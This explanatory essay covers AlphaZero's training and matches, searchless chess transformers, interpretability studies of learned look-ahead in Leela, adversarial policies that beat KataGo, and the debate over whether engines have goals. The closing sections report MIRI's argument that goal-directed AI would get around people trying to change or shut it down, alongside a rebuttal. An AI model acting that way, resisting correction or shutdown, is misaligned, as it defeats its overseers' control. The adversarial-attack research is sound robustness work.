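loss = (z − v)² − Σ π log p + k‖θ‖²

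The first term is the squared difference between the game's result, z, and the network's value forecast. If the player to move went on to win, z is 1, so a forecast of 0.2 gives an error of (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64, and a forecast of 0.9 gives only 0.01. Either player could win from a balanced position, so the network minimizes its expected error by forecasting the average result of positions like it.

The second term, for the policy, is minus the sum over all moves of the share of visits times the logarithm of the network's probability. Suppose the search gave 80% of its visits to one move and 20% to another. If the network had given each a probability of 0.5, this term would be 0.69. It reaches its minimum, 0.50, when the network's probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2, so minimizing it trains the policy to match the visit shares.

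The last term is the sum of the squares of all the weights, times a small constant k (0.0001 in AlphaGo Zero). It discourages large weights, which makes the network less likely to memorise individual games.

The network is a stack of layers of the type used in image recognition. Each layer combines every square with its neighbours, so information spreads across the board over several layers. Chess Programming Wiki's *AlphaZero* describes one initial layer and 19 blocks of two layers each, followed by separate branches for the policy and the value.

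### Why the search can teach the network

A network that trains on its own games has no outside source of good moves, but it improves because the search usually chooses better moves than the policy that guides it. In the example above, the policy gave B a probability of 0.6 and A only 0.2. If A receives 70% of the 800 visits, its training target becomes 0.7, and the network learns to rate A higher in similar positions. The search then starts from a better policy and can use its 800 simulations to make finer distinctions, which improves the target again. Stockfish's first network learned in a similar way to predict the scores of a deeper search, but AlphaZero repeats the step continuously and starts without a human-written evaluation.

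The search has an advantage over the policy because it looks at later positions, which are closer to the end of the game and usually easier to judge. In some of them the game is over and the result is certain. This must matter most early in training, when the network's forecasts are noise and only finished games give reliable information. The network's value estimates presumably become accurate for late positions first, and the search then carries that accuracy back to earlier ones. This is a rough version of solving tic-tac-toe by working backwards from finished games.

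*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017), the AlphaGo Zero paper, connects the loop to a much older method called *policy iteration*. This method alternates between estimating how well the current way of playing does and changing it to choose moves that those estimates rate higher. In AlphaGo Zero, self-play results supply the estimates and the search supplies the better moves. *Simulation-based search* also classes AlphaZero as a form of policy iteration.

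Policy iteration provably reaches perfect play on problems small enough for a table to hold every state. That proof doesn't cover a network that approximates 10⁴⁴ chess positions, and earlier research had given reasons to expect problems such as fluctuating strength or forgetting what was learned. AlphaGo Zero's strength instead rose smoothly throughout training, and AlphaZero reached similar performance in each of several training runs.

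After 3 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero played like a human beginner, mainly trying to capture stones. After 19 hours, its play took account of which groups would live and of influence over territory. After 70 hours, its games were balanced and involved several fights at once. It learned ladders, long chase sequences that human beginners meet in their first lessons, only very late.

### What DeepMind removed between AlphaGo and AlphaZero

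The first AlphaGo depended heavily on human games. Its developers trained a policy network on 30 million positions from an online Go server until it could predict the human player's move 57% of the time, compared with about 44% for the best earlier result. They then improved a copy of this network by having it play against its own earlier versions.

The value network was separate. When it was trained on whole games, it memorised them, because successive positions in a game differ by one stone but share the same result. Its squared error was 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on new ones. To fix this, the team generated 30 million self-play games and trained the network on one position from each, which brought both errors to about 0.23.

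AlphaGo still used rollouts, and a third, much smaller policy chose the moves in them. This policy picked the human move only 24% of the time, but it took 2 microseconds per move, compared with 3 milliseconds for the large network. AlphaGo scored each leaf by averaging the value network's forecast and the result of one rollout. Silver and colleagues found that the version using this average won at least 95% of its games against versions that used only one of the two.

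AlphaGo's developers also found that the human-trained policy guided the search better than the copy improved by self-play, even though the copy was the stronger player. Their explanation was that humans consider a variety of promising moves, while the improved copy had learned to concentrate on a single best one. AlphaGo Zero's training dealt with this by teaching the policy to match how the search's visits were spread across moves, not just to predict the move the search chose.

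AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015, running on 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 graphics chips. It evaluated thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue did in its match against Kasparov. A stronger version beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016. AlphaGo won some games by very few points because its objective counted only whether it won, not by how much.

AlphaGo Zero dropped the human games, the hand-designed input features and the rollouts, and merged the policy and value networks into one. To measure the effect of the new architecture, its developers trained four networks on the same set of games. Switching to a newer type of layer added over 600 Elo points, and merging the two networks added about 600 more. They attribute the second gain partly to speed, but mainly to the single network having to learn a representation of the board that works for both choosing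 moves and evaluating positions.

The same paper tests whether human games would have helped. The team trained a network of the same design to predict expert moves. It predicted those moves, and the winners of professional games, more accurately than the self-taught network did. The program trained on human games also reached a decent level sooner, but the self-taught program beat it after less than 24 hours of training and reached a higher level in the end.

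| Program | Human games in training | Networks | Rollouts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, 2015 | Yes | Separate policy and value | Yes | 5–0 against Fan Hui |
| AlphaGo, 2016 | Yes | Separate policy and value | Yes | 4–1 against Lee Sedol |
| AlphaGo Master, January 2017 | Yes, at the start | One | Yes | 60–0 online against top professionals |
| AlphaGo Zero, October 2017 | No | One | No | 100–0 against the 2016 AlphaGo, 89–11 against Master |
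| AlphaZero, December 2017 | No | One for each game | No | Wins at chess, shogi and Go |

The 100–0 result came after three days of training and 4.9 million games. AlphaGo Zero used a single machine with four tensor processing units (TPUs), Google's chips for neural networks, and its opponent used 48. AlphaGo Zero played Master after a 40-day run with a larger network and 29 million games.

Most of the changes from AlphaGo Zero to AlphaZero removed features specific to Go. A Go position can be rotated or mirrored without affecting play, so AlphaGo Zero turned each training position into eight. Chess and shogi lack this symmetry because pawns only move forward, so AlphaZero doesn't use it. AlphaZero also estimates the expected result instead of the probability of winning, which allows for draws. It always generates training games with its latest network, whereas AlphaGo Zero used the best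 network so far and replaced it only when a new one won more than 55% of 400 test games.

Chess was a less natural fit than Go for AlphaZero's network, whose layers apply the same pattern detectors everywhere on the board. In Go, a stone follows the same rules at every point, but a chess pawn can move two squares only from its starting rank, and a queen can cross the whole board in one move. AlphaZero still used the same network design and search settings for chess, shogi and Go. Only the amount of exploration noise and, in the final version, the schedule for the size of the training steps varied by game.

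### AlphaZero's training and matches

DeepMind announced AlphaZero in a preprint in December 2017 and published the full evaluation in *Science* a year later as *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues). The figures here come from the *Science* paper unless they carry another date.

| | Chess | Shogi | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training time | 9 hours | 12 hours | 13 days |
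| First point ahead of an earlier champion | Stockfish, after 4 hours | Elmo, after 2 hours | The 2016 AlphaGo, after 30 hours |
| Positions per second, AlphaZero | 60,000 | 60,000 | 16,000 (2017 preprint) |
| Positions per second, opponent | 60 million | 25 million | not given |
| Opponent in the main match | Stockfish 8 | Elmo | AlphaGo Zero |
| AlphaZero's result | 155 wins, 839 draws, 6 losses | 91.2% wins | 61% wins |

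The training times became famous, especially the four hours in chess, but they are somewhat misleading because the training used so much hardware. The self-play games were generated on 5,000 TPUs, and the network was trained on another 16 of a newer type. A single TPU would have needed more than five years to generate the games that the 5,000 produced in nine hours. The preprint reports 44 million training games for chess, or more than 1,300 per second.

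For the matches, AlphaZero ran on one machine with four TPUs and 44 processor cores. Each side had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move. AlphaZero spent a twentieth of its remaining time on each move, so it had nine minutes for its first, enough to search about 32 million positions. In training, it ran 800 simulations per move.

In chess, AlphaZero scored 57.45%, equivalent to a lead of about 52 Elo points. Its 155 wins and 6 losses look more one-sided because 84% of the games were draws. AlphaZero also beat Stockfish with a tenth of its opponent's thinking time, searching about one position for every 10,000 of Stockfish's. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, told VentureBeat that a grandmaster probably looks at only about 100 positions per decision, so AlphaZero still examined far more positions than a human would.

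The shogi result was much more lopsided. AlphaZero won 98.2% of the games in which it moved first against Elmo, the 2017 world computer shogi champion. With a hundredth of Elmo's thinking time, it still won 46%. AlphaZero also beat another strong shogi program, Aperyqhapaq, and beat Elmo again at the championship's faster time limits of 10 minutes per game and 10 seconds per move.

The Go match is weaker evidence than it appears in the table. The opponent was a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days, and DeepMind had trained the strongest version more than four times as long. The match does show that the general program could make up for losing the symmetry trick, which had given AlphaGo Zero eight times as much data from each game.

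AlphaZero found human chess openings on its own. It frequently played each of the 12 most popular openings in an online database at some stage of its training. Its play after the opening was less familiar. DeepMind's *AlphaZero* (2018) quotes the grandmaster Matthew Sadler, who had studied thousands of its games, on how its pieces "swarm around the opponent's king". It often gave up pieces for an advantage that came only much later. Its shogi was stranger still. A shogi player told ChessBase about games that AlphaZero won after moving its king to the middle of the board and back to its corner.

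### The dispute over the 2017 match

The first match against Stockfish had only 100 games. AlphaZero won 28 (25 of them as White), drew 72 and lost none. Chess programmers accepted that the method was a breakthrough but objected to the match conditions, and chess24 lists three complaints.

Stockfish had 1 GB of memory for its transposition table. At the 70 million positions per second reported in the preprint, a one-minute search covers 4.2 billion positions, which leaves about a quarter of a byte for each. The table would have overflowed constantly, so Stockfish would have had to search many positions again.

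Both sides had one minute for every move. Stockfish's developers had put a lot of work into how the engine decides when to spend longer on a move, and the fixed time made that work useless. The third complaint was that Stockfish ran on an unusual number of processor threads, 64. Critics also called AlphaZero's hardware, four TPUs, a supercomputer, and few people outside Google could judge how powerful it was.

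The *Science* paper changed nearly all of this. Silver and colleagues copied Stockfish's settings from the 2016 Top Chess Engine Championship, with 44 threads on 44 cores, a 32 GB hash table and endgame databases. Both sides managed their own clocks. Because critics had said Stockfish 8 was out of date, they added a match against the newest development version, from January 2018. They also played a match in which Stockfish used a strong opening book and AlphaZero had none, and another that started from the opening positions of the 2016 championship. AlphaZero won all these matches.

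ChessBase wrote that the 2018 result was roughly the same as in 2017, with a performance of +104 Elo. That figure fits the 2017 match, where AlphaZero's 64 points out of 100 correspond to a lead of 100 Elo, but the main 2018 match gives only about half that lead. The critics therefore seem to have been right that the conditions in 2017 hurt Stockfish, although those conditions can't explain the whole difference, since the two matches also had different time limits and hardware. Any critics who expected fair conditions to reverse the result were wrong.

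The hardware objection is hard to settle because Stockfish can't use TPUs, and AlphaZero would be hopelessly slow without them or something similar. The AlphaZero team says one of these TPUs is about as fast as a Titan V graphics card. ChessBase considered that card nearly identical in performance to one that cost $1,200. Four of the $1,200 cards, enough for a powerful computer but not a supercomputer, would have cost less than $5,000.

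AlphaZero's lead didn't last. Ratings from different tests aren't directly comparable, but Stockfish 11's gain of 150 points, compared with AlphaZero's lead of 52, suggests that alpha-beta search had caught up even before Stockfish adopted a network. AlphaZero had shown that an engine can do without nearly everything people know about chess, but not that one search method is better than the other.

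### What AlphaZero is still given

The preprint includes a full list of the knowledge that AlphaZero gets from its programmers. Three items on it matter most.

- *The rules, as code.* As in Stockfish, hand-written code works out each new position during the search, detects the end of the game and scores the result. The network has no part in it.
- *The board encoding.* A chess position reaches the network as 119 grids of 8 × 8 numbers. Twelve grids mark where each type of piece stands, six for each player, and two count repetitions. The input includes these 14 grids for the current position and the seven before it, which makes 112. The other seven record the player's colour, the number of moves so far, the castling rights of both sides and the number of moves without progress. Shogi takes 362 grids and Go takes 17.
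- *The set of moves.* The policy has a fixed list of outputs. In chess there are 64 squares to move from and 73 ways to move from each, which gives 4,672 entries. Shogi has 11,259, including the placing of captured pieces, and Go has 362, one for each point and one for passing. The rules code sets the probability of every illegal move to zero.

The programmers' remaining help was minor. They used the typical number of legal moves in each game to set the amount of exploration noise, and cut off very long games, which counted as draws in chess and shogi. AlphaZero has no piece values, opening book or endgame databases.

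The details of the encoding made little difference. When Silver and colleagues gave the network a plain list of chess and shogi moves instead of the grids, it trained slightly more slowly and reached almost the same strength. The rules mattered much more, since every simulation and every training result depended on them. "No domain knowledge except the rules" therefore excludes less knowledge than it seems to. AlphaZero never had to learn how a knight moves or what checkmate is, and it could try out any line of play in a perfect simulator any number of times.

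AlphaZero replaced two of the five parts of an engine. It learns its evaluation from self-play, and its search is a general method with nothing specific to chess. People still wrote the model of the rules, the objective and the input and output channel, much as they did for Deep Blue, though MuZero later removed the rules from the search. To add a fourth game to AlphaZero, a programmer would have to write those three parts again and train a new network from random weights, as DeepMind did for chess, shogi and Go. The network that learned chess can't take a shogi position as input.

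## How much comes from search, how much from the network, and where both fail

AlphaZero's search and network improve each other during training, so it is hard to tell which accounts for the finished program's strength. The simplest test is to switch the search off. The program then passes the current position through its network once and plays the move with the highest probability.

### The same network with and without search

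Silver and colleagues did this with the AlphaGo Zero network that had trained for 40 days. In a tournament with five seconds per move, the network alone earned a rating of 3,055 and the full program earned 5,185. On the same scale, the AlphaGo that beat the professional Fan Hui 5–0 was rated 3,144, and the one that beat Lee Sedol was rated 3,739. The network alone examined no later positions, yet it was only 89 points below the Fan Hui version. By the Elo formula, it would score about 37 points in 100 games against that version.

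The search added another 2,130 points, although the exact size of so large a gap means little.

These numbers also don't cleanly separate the network's contribution from the search's, because the network reached 3,055 points by learning from searches, and the search relies just as much on the network.

Outsiders can repeat the test in chess with Leela Chess Zero, an open-source rebuild of AlphaZero trained with computing power from volunteers (*Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, 2025). Its developers have since replaced AlphaZero's image-recognition layers with a *transformer*, the type of network behind today's language models. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) quotes an April 2026 list that rates Leela at 3444 and Stockfish at 3652.

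Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, entered the AlphaZero and Leela networks in one tournament, each in three versions. One played the policy's top move. Another tried every legal move and chose the one that led to the best value, which is a one-ply search. The third ran 400 simulations per move.

| Network | Policy only | Value only | 400 simulations |
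|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

A short tree search added 693 points to AlphaZero's policy and 566 to Leela's. Longer searches add more, but with diminishing returns. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes a program that scored 1,658 points with no search and 3,251 with 100,000 simulations per move. The last tenfold increase in simulations added only 137 points.

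### Chess without search

Ruoss and colleagues also wanted to know how well a network could play if it was designed from the start to work without search. They took 10 million human games from the website Lichess, containing about 530 million positions. Stockfish 16 spent 50 milliseconds on each legal move in every position to estimate the chance of winning after it. This produced 15.3 billion estimates and would have taken a single processor about 24 years.

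The researchers trained transformers to predict these estimates. The largest, with 270 million parameters (adjustable weights), takes a position and one legal move and sorts the move into one of 128 ranges, from a near-certain loss to a near-certain win. To play, the program rates every legal move this way and picks the one with the best forecast.

The program reached a rating of 2895 against humans in blitz (fast) games on Lichess, which is grandmaster level there. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, almost the same as AlphaZero with 400 simulations. Memorization can't explain this, because only 1.33% of the puzzle positions were in the training data.

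Against other programs on Lichess, the network's rating was only 2299. Ruoss and colleagues offer several possible reasons. Humans often resign lost games, while programs play on and sometimes avoid losing. Humans and programs rarely play each other, so their ratings may not be comparable. The network also makes occasional tactical mistakes, and programs may exploit these more reliably than people do.

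Some of the network's weaknesses come from having no search and no memory. Its input is only the current position, so it can't detect when a move would repeat a position for the third time and allow a draw. In easily won positions, many moves fall into the top range of the network's ratings, and the program may start one winning plan and switch to another on the next move. The team added a check for repetitions and, when the network rated its top five moves above 99%, used Stockfish to confirm this and choose among the five. The 2895 rating therefore includes a little help from Stockfish's search in games that were already won.

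The network was weaker than its teacher, with a rating of 2299 in the researchers' own tournament, compared with 2711 for Stockfish at 50 milliseconds per legal move. Later networks have narrowed the gap. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes a Leela network of 191 million parameters whose attention mechanism adapts to the way chess pieces move. On a scale that keeps the 2024 network at 2299, it reached 2374 with a single pass and 2466 when it evaluated every legal move. The single pass needs about one fifty-sixth of the older network's computation per move.

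The ratings depend on the choice of opponents. When *CHSM8* (2026) rated the 2024 networks in games against Stockfish, the one with 136 million parameters was rated 2584 and the one with 270 million 2505, although the larger one had done better in the original tournament. Higher puzzle accuracy doesn't always mean stronger play, either. In *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026), the self-play training method that produced the highest puzzle accuracy did not improve playing strength.

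Even so, no searchless network in these tests comes close to the best engines. Stockfish was rated 2935 in the 2024 tournament with a second and a half per position, and competitive games allow far more time than that. A network alone can play fast chess at about grandmaster level, but superhuman strength has so far required search. Better networks also help engines that search. Monroe and colleagues found that the new design added more than 100 points to Leela's rating with search, and Leela used it to beat Stockfish in the final of a TCEC knockout event.

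### Look-ahead inside the network

"Without search" means that the program's code contains no search procedure. Training might still have shaped some of the network's many layers to work through future moves, or the network might instead rely on a huge collection of rules of thumb about the current position.

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues tested this in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), using one of Leela's networks with the tree search switched off. The network has 15 layers and 109 million parameters, and it stores a separate list of numbers for each of the 64 squares. In every layer, 24 *attention heads* pass information between squares. Each head has a weight for each of the 4,096 pairs of squares, which sets how much one square's list takes from the other's. The researchers guessed that the network would store information about a future move in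 the list for the square where the piece would land.

"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning line. Removing the puzzles that a weaker network could solve and keeping those that Leela's network got right left about 22,500. In one of these puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn captures it, and a white rook moves to h4, giving checkmate. If the network plays the knight move because of the checkmate, its information about h4 should affect its choice of that move, two plies before the rook gets there.

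To check, the researchers made a small change to each position, such as adding or removing a piece, that strongly affected Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network's. In a technique called *activation patching*, they ran Leela's network on both versions, copied the numbers for one square in one layer from the run on the changed position into the run on the original, and let the network finish. If the network then gives the correct move a lower probability, its choice depended on the information stored for that square.

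Copying the numbers for the landing square of the third ply had a large effect. In the tenth layer, it was equivalent, on average, to the probability of the correct first move falling from 50% to 13%. Among the 61 squares with no obvious role, even the largest effect in each puzzle averaged only a fall from 50% to about 37%.

One attention head seemed to carry information from the landing square of the third ply back to that of the first. The network has about 1.5 million attention weights. Setting only the one that links these two squares to zero lowered the correct move's probability at least as sharply as a drop from 50% to 18% in over a tenth of the puzzles. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero had a much smaller effect. Other heads connect squares that are a knight's, bishop's or rook's move apart. When the researchers blocked the heads for the relevant piece from passing on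 information from the third ply's landing square, the probability fell at least that sharply in 60% of the puzzles they tested.

Finally, they trained a *probe*, a small model that predicts a fact from a network's internal numbers. Given the landing square of the first move, the probe identified the landing square of the third ply with 92% accuracy. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on a copy of the network with random weights, so the information must have come from Leela's training. A probe alone can't show that the network uses this information, but the other experiments show that it does.

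The puzzles were hard tactical ones that the network solved, so the results are weak evidence about ordinary positions. In 83% of them, compared with 47% of the original puzzles, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, usually to accept a sacrifice. The effects were weaker in the other 17%. Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play per puzzle and did not work out the full procedure that the network uses.

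Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the tests to the fifth and seventh plies. The signal weakened with distance, and the seventh ply seemed close to the limit. Cruz also examined 609 puzzles with two first moves that were about equally good. Disturbing the information about the third ply of one line often made the network more likely to start the other line. This suggests the network weighs alternatives, which the earlier study had not tested.

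Cruz says these results can't rule out sophisticated pattern matching. A network might have learned to recognise "knight sacrifice on g6 with a rook ready for h4" as a single pattern, without considering the moves in order. But the head that carries information back from the third ply also carries it back from the fifth when the landing squares form a similar sequence. Such a general mechanism is harder to explain as a collection of memorised tricks, although the two are not sharply distinct.

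In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) split a newer Leela network's computation into thousands of simpler features. For each position, they found the 100 features that most influenced each of the network's top two moves. The two sets overlapped by 7% on average, and by less than 2% when the network strongly preferred one move. The network therefore seems to assess different moves at the same time, along largely separate paths, whereas alpha-beta search examines one line after another.

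These findings limit what people can learn from reading Leela's code. A programmer can find every place where Stockfish's code examines a future move in its search, but Leela's search code shows only part of its look-ahead, because the rest happens in the network's learned weights. Removing the search code would leave the look-ahead in the weights intact. Watching Leela play wouldn't reveal it either, since, as *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026) points out, a strong move doesn't show how the player found it.

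The look-ahead that researchers have found covers only a few plies of chess, and the network still outputs the result as a set of move probabilities. But nobody programmed it. The network learned it while being trained only to predict the search's choices and the results of games. Jenner and colleagues mention that similar learned procedures could bring new risks in other systems, and suggest Leela as a safe place to study them.

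### When the network finds the right move and plays another

Knowing that a network looks ahead is also not enough to predict its moves. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move the same Leela network would play if its computation stopped after each layer. The network's strength rose unevenly, reaching a rating of 1670 after 14 of the 15 layers and 2268 after the last.

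In 8,648 hard puzzles, however, some earlier layer preferred the winning move but the final output did not. The network solved 23,601 puzzles that met the same standards of difficulty, so these failures are common. In nearly half of them, the winning move led to checkmate. Sandmann and colleagues repeated the 2024 experiments on the failed puzzles and found that look-ahead worked much as it did in the solved ones.

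About 87% of the lost solutions involved a sacrifice, and in two thirds of the cases the network chose a quiet move instead. Its later layers increasingly favoured safe play. To test whether this was the cause, the researchers adjusted the internal numbers in a late layer so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats. This recovered 71.7% of the lost solutions, but it also made the network fail some puzzles it had previously solved. A preference for safety is probably sensible in most games but a handicap in puzzles, where the winning move is often a sacrifice. The researchers don't know exactly how the network implements this preference, and they tested its effects in only one network.

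Lin and colleagues traced a simpler failure. White could checkmate in one move, but the network gave that move a probability of only 28.8% and ranked a pawn capture higher. When the researchers removed a white pawn that had nothing to do with the checkmate, the probability rose to 91.7%. They concluded that the network had given too much weight to White's defence.

Tree search corrects most failures of this kind. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that Leela uses in training, it gave an average of 93.1% of its visits to the correct move in the lost puzzles. The search uses the hand-coded rules to play out the sacrifice and, in many of these puzzles, reaches a checkmate, whose value is certain. The network's low probability for the winning move only makes the search take longer to find it.

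### How to beat a superhuman Go engine

Some of a network's mistakes persist even with much more search. KataGo, one of the strongest open-source Go programs, combines a self-taught network with tree search, as AlphaZero does. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained another program to beat it. Their program learned by reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), playing against a fixed copy of KataGo instead of against itself. Its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could therefore learn to exploit KataGo's weaknesses without becoming good at Go.

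An adversarial program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings by inducing serious blunders. Human amateurs easily beat the adversarial program, according to *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025). In the best-known version of the attack, the program lets KataGo build a large ring of connected stones, then gradually surrounds it. KataGo evaluates the ring as safe until it can no longer be saved, and its capture decides the game.

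The strategy is simple enough for people to learn. One of the researchers, a strong amateur player, studied the attacking program's games and used its method to beat superhuman Go programs consistently without a computer's help. The attack also worked against other superhuman Go programs without further training, so KataGo is not the only program that makes this mistake.

Giving KataGo more time did not reliably protect it from the attack. Wang and colleagues found that the attack still worked when KataGo made 10 million visits per move, compared with the 1,600 simulations that AlphaGo Zero used in training. This is probably because the search depends on the network to evaluate the positions it reaches. In a chess puzzle, searching a few more plies may lead to checkmate, which the rules code identifies even if the network misjudged the position. Surrounding a large group in Go takes many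 moves, so most of the search ends in positions where the network still wrongly evaluates the group as safe, and averaging those evaluations doesn't remove an error they all share.

KataGo's developer responded by adding positions from the attacks to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a retrained attacker won 65% of its games against the December 2023 version at 4,096 visits per move. In February 2024 the developer added positions from this attack too. Another attacker, which used a larger and more elongated ring, then won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version at 65,536 visits per move. A third attacker instead got KataGo to give away two stones for nothing.

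The defences helped somewhat, since the later attackers won less often than the original. But each new version of KataGo lost to a variation on an attack it had already trained against. In December 2025, *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* still cited these attacks as examples of mistakes by superhuman programs. It also mentions that ELF OpenGo, another strong program, often mishandled ladders, the chase sequences that AlphaGo Zero learned late.

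These results also show a weakness in ratings. By the Elo formula, a 97% score would put the attacker about 600 points above KataGo. But amateurs beat the attacker, and KataGo beats amateurs who don't know the trick, so no single scale can rank all three. A program that trains on its own games also mostly plays opponents that share its habits.

KataGo is superhuman on average and plays far better than people in almost every game, but it can still have gaps that an amateur can exploit. The weakness was not apparent from KataGo's rating or its ordinary games, and researchers found it only when they trained a program to look for it.

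## Whether an engine has a goal

People often describe engines as trying to win, and some arguments about AI risk depend on this being more than a figure of speech. Someone who describes KataGo this way will predict most of its games well, but won't expect it to let an amateur surround a ring of its stones.

### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, used a chess computer to explain when such talk makes sense. An opponent could try to predict the computer's next move in three ways:

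- From the *physical stance*, the opponent traces the electric currents through the machine. This would work in principle but is hopeless in practice.
- From the *design stance*, the opponent follows the program's instructions and assumes that every part works as its designers intended.
- From the *intentional stance*, the opponent assumes that the computer has certain information and certain goals, such as checkmate, and works out the most rational move.

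Dennett wrote that the best chess computers of the time were already too complex for even their designers to predict from the program. An opponent's best hope was to look for the best move and expect the computer to play it.

Dennett calls anything that people can predict in this way an *intentional system*. The prediction works whether or not the system really has beliefs and desires, so the choice of stance is practical. The same person can treat the computer as rational when playing against it, as a program when redesigning it and as a physical object when repairing it. Dennett adds that an opponent can reject the intentional stance, but will then lose to the machine.

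The intentional stance is less useful for predicting a superhuman engine's individual moves. To predict Stockfish's move by looking for the best one, a player would have to be as strong as Stockfish, a difficulty Dennett had already noted. A human opponent can still predict with near certainty that Stockfish will win, without knowing which moves it will play.

A text published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, makes the stronger claim that no account of how AlphaGo computes its moves should predict them systematically better than the assumption that they lead to a win. By this reasoning, anyone who could predict how its moves would systematically differ from winning ones would have found a flaw in its play.

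People have found such flaws. A player who knows the attack on KataGo can predict from the network's weakness that the program will neglect its ring of stones until too late. A programmer who knows that an engine stops searching at eight plies can predict that it will throw away pawns to delay the loss of its queen beyond that depth. Dennett expected this too, since predictions from the intentional stance assume a good design and fail where the design is bad.

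The philosopher Stephen Stich objected to Dennett's reliance on both usefulness and an ideal of rationality. According to *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011), any object would count as an intentional system if assuming it behaves rationally helped people predict it. The ideal of rationality causes less trouble in chess than elsewhere, because every position has a definite result under perfect play. But usefulness comes in degrees and depends on what someone wants to predict. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* applies this to AI safety and recommends that researchers stop asking whether a system "is" an agent.

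Dennett claimed little more than this for the chess computer. He called its rationality "pinched and artificial" because, unlike any person or animal, it is a machine for playing chess.

### Stockfish as an example of relentlessness

*The Problem*, an essay by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), uses Stockfish as an example of goal-oriented behaviour. MIRI is a nonprofit that expects superhuman AI to cause human extinction unless governments intervene. The essay defines goal-oriented behaviour as persistently changing the world in ways that yield a specific long-term outcome, which doesn't require human-like desires or emotions. It observes that Stockfish never goes easy on an opponent out of fairness or mercy, immediately switches to another plan if the opponent blocks one, and anticipates obstacles and prepares for them many moves ahead.

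These are accurate descriptions of Stockfish's play, and its code explains all of them. Its scores include no term for mercy. It has no plans to give up under pressure, because each time it has to move, it starts a new search from the current position and keeps little from the last one except a table of scores. Its foresight is the search itself. Stockfish therefore plays a long game as a series of separate calculations, and it runs each one only when another program requests it.

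MIRI extends the example to far more capable systems. It argues that solving problems over a long time horizon is essentially the same thing as goal-oriented behaviour, because plans keep going wrong in a large and surprising world. A system that succeeds anyway must be persistent and good at getting around obstacles. Those obstacles include any person who stands in the way and any attempt to change the system's goal or shut it down. MIRI grants that goal-oriented behaviour isn't enough for superintelligence, since Stockfish has it, but considers it very close to necessary.

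### What a chess program leaves undone

Stockfish handles every obstacle on the board and none off it. *Chess bots do not have goals*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes this the main objection to MIRI's example. Its author lists things that a system trying to win might do and a chess program does not:

- It doesn't claim a win when the opponent makes an illegal move, and doesn't make illegal moves of its own.
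- It doesn't try to frustrate human opponents or lure weak ones into mistakes.
- It doesn't look for more games to win.

One explanation for this is how the program was trained. After training, it gets no reward for winning or feedback for losing. During training, only legal moves ever earned a reward, so any part of the network that dealt with the outside world would have wasted computing power.

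Some of the details are wrong or too general. The author says that a chess bot doesn't know that the positions it receives come from the same game, but AlphaZero's input includes the seven previous positions. A game program can also lure an opponent into mistakes. The program that beat KataGo did so because its training rewarded it for beating one particular opponent. This exception still fits the author's explanation, and the attacking program made only legal moves.

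The main argument doesn't depend on these details. The author accepts that the program optimizes winning, or something close to it, over legal chess moves. But many different preferences would produce the same chess moves. Only a few of them would look like "trying to win" in the wider world, and training on chess gives no reason to expect one of those few.

A MIRI staff member who worked on *The Problem* agreed in the comments that chess programs are safe, but said this is because they are not very general, "not because they aren't pursuing goals". A chess program has so few possible outputs that someone could list them all in advance and check whether any could kill people. AlphaZero's list for chess has 4,672 entries. Nobody could do the same for a general system in every setting where people might use it. The staff member had never heard anyone at MIRI say that a chess bot would become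 dangerous with enough optimization.

In this account, the chess example was meant to answer the common objections that AI will never beat humans at cognitive tasks and that it will never pursue a goal robustly over a long time. Stockfish is a counterexample to both, at least if a long chess game counts as a long time.

The author then rejected the number of outputs as the test and proposed the narrowness of the training environment instead. A language model has practically endless possible outputs, but the author believes that learning to play chess well wouldn't give it a desire to win, because training would reward only good moves. Counting outputs has another problem. A computer keyboard has only about a hundred keys, each harmless on its own, but a person can do a lot of damage by pressing them in the right order. A chess program's moves are safe mainly because no sequence of them does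 anything except move pieces.

Another commenter pointed to what the network can represent. AlphaGo's network represents the board and the opponent's possible moves, and with an estimated 8.2 million parameters, it may not have had room for much else. But size can't be the whole explanation, because the newer Leela network has 191 million parameters, more than 20 times as many, and is still trained only on chess.

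The author also complains that *The Problem* uses the word "goal" about 80 times without defining it. That is only partly fair, since the essay does define goal-oriented behaviour. But "goal" can mean at least three things in an engine, and the two sides don't always use it in the same sense.

### Three meanings of "goal"

An engine's "goal" can mean the result that training rewards, the score that the search maximizes, or a preference that would carry over to new situations.

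| Meaning | Stockfish 19 | AlphaZero |
|---|---|---|
| What training rewards | The network: matching a Leela network's scores. The whole program: winning test games | The value: forecasting the result. The policy: matching the search's visits |
| What the search maximizes | The score that comes back from the leaves if both sides choose their best moves | The average value of the positions examined after a move |
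| What carries over | Play in new chess positions | Play in new positions of the one game it trained on |

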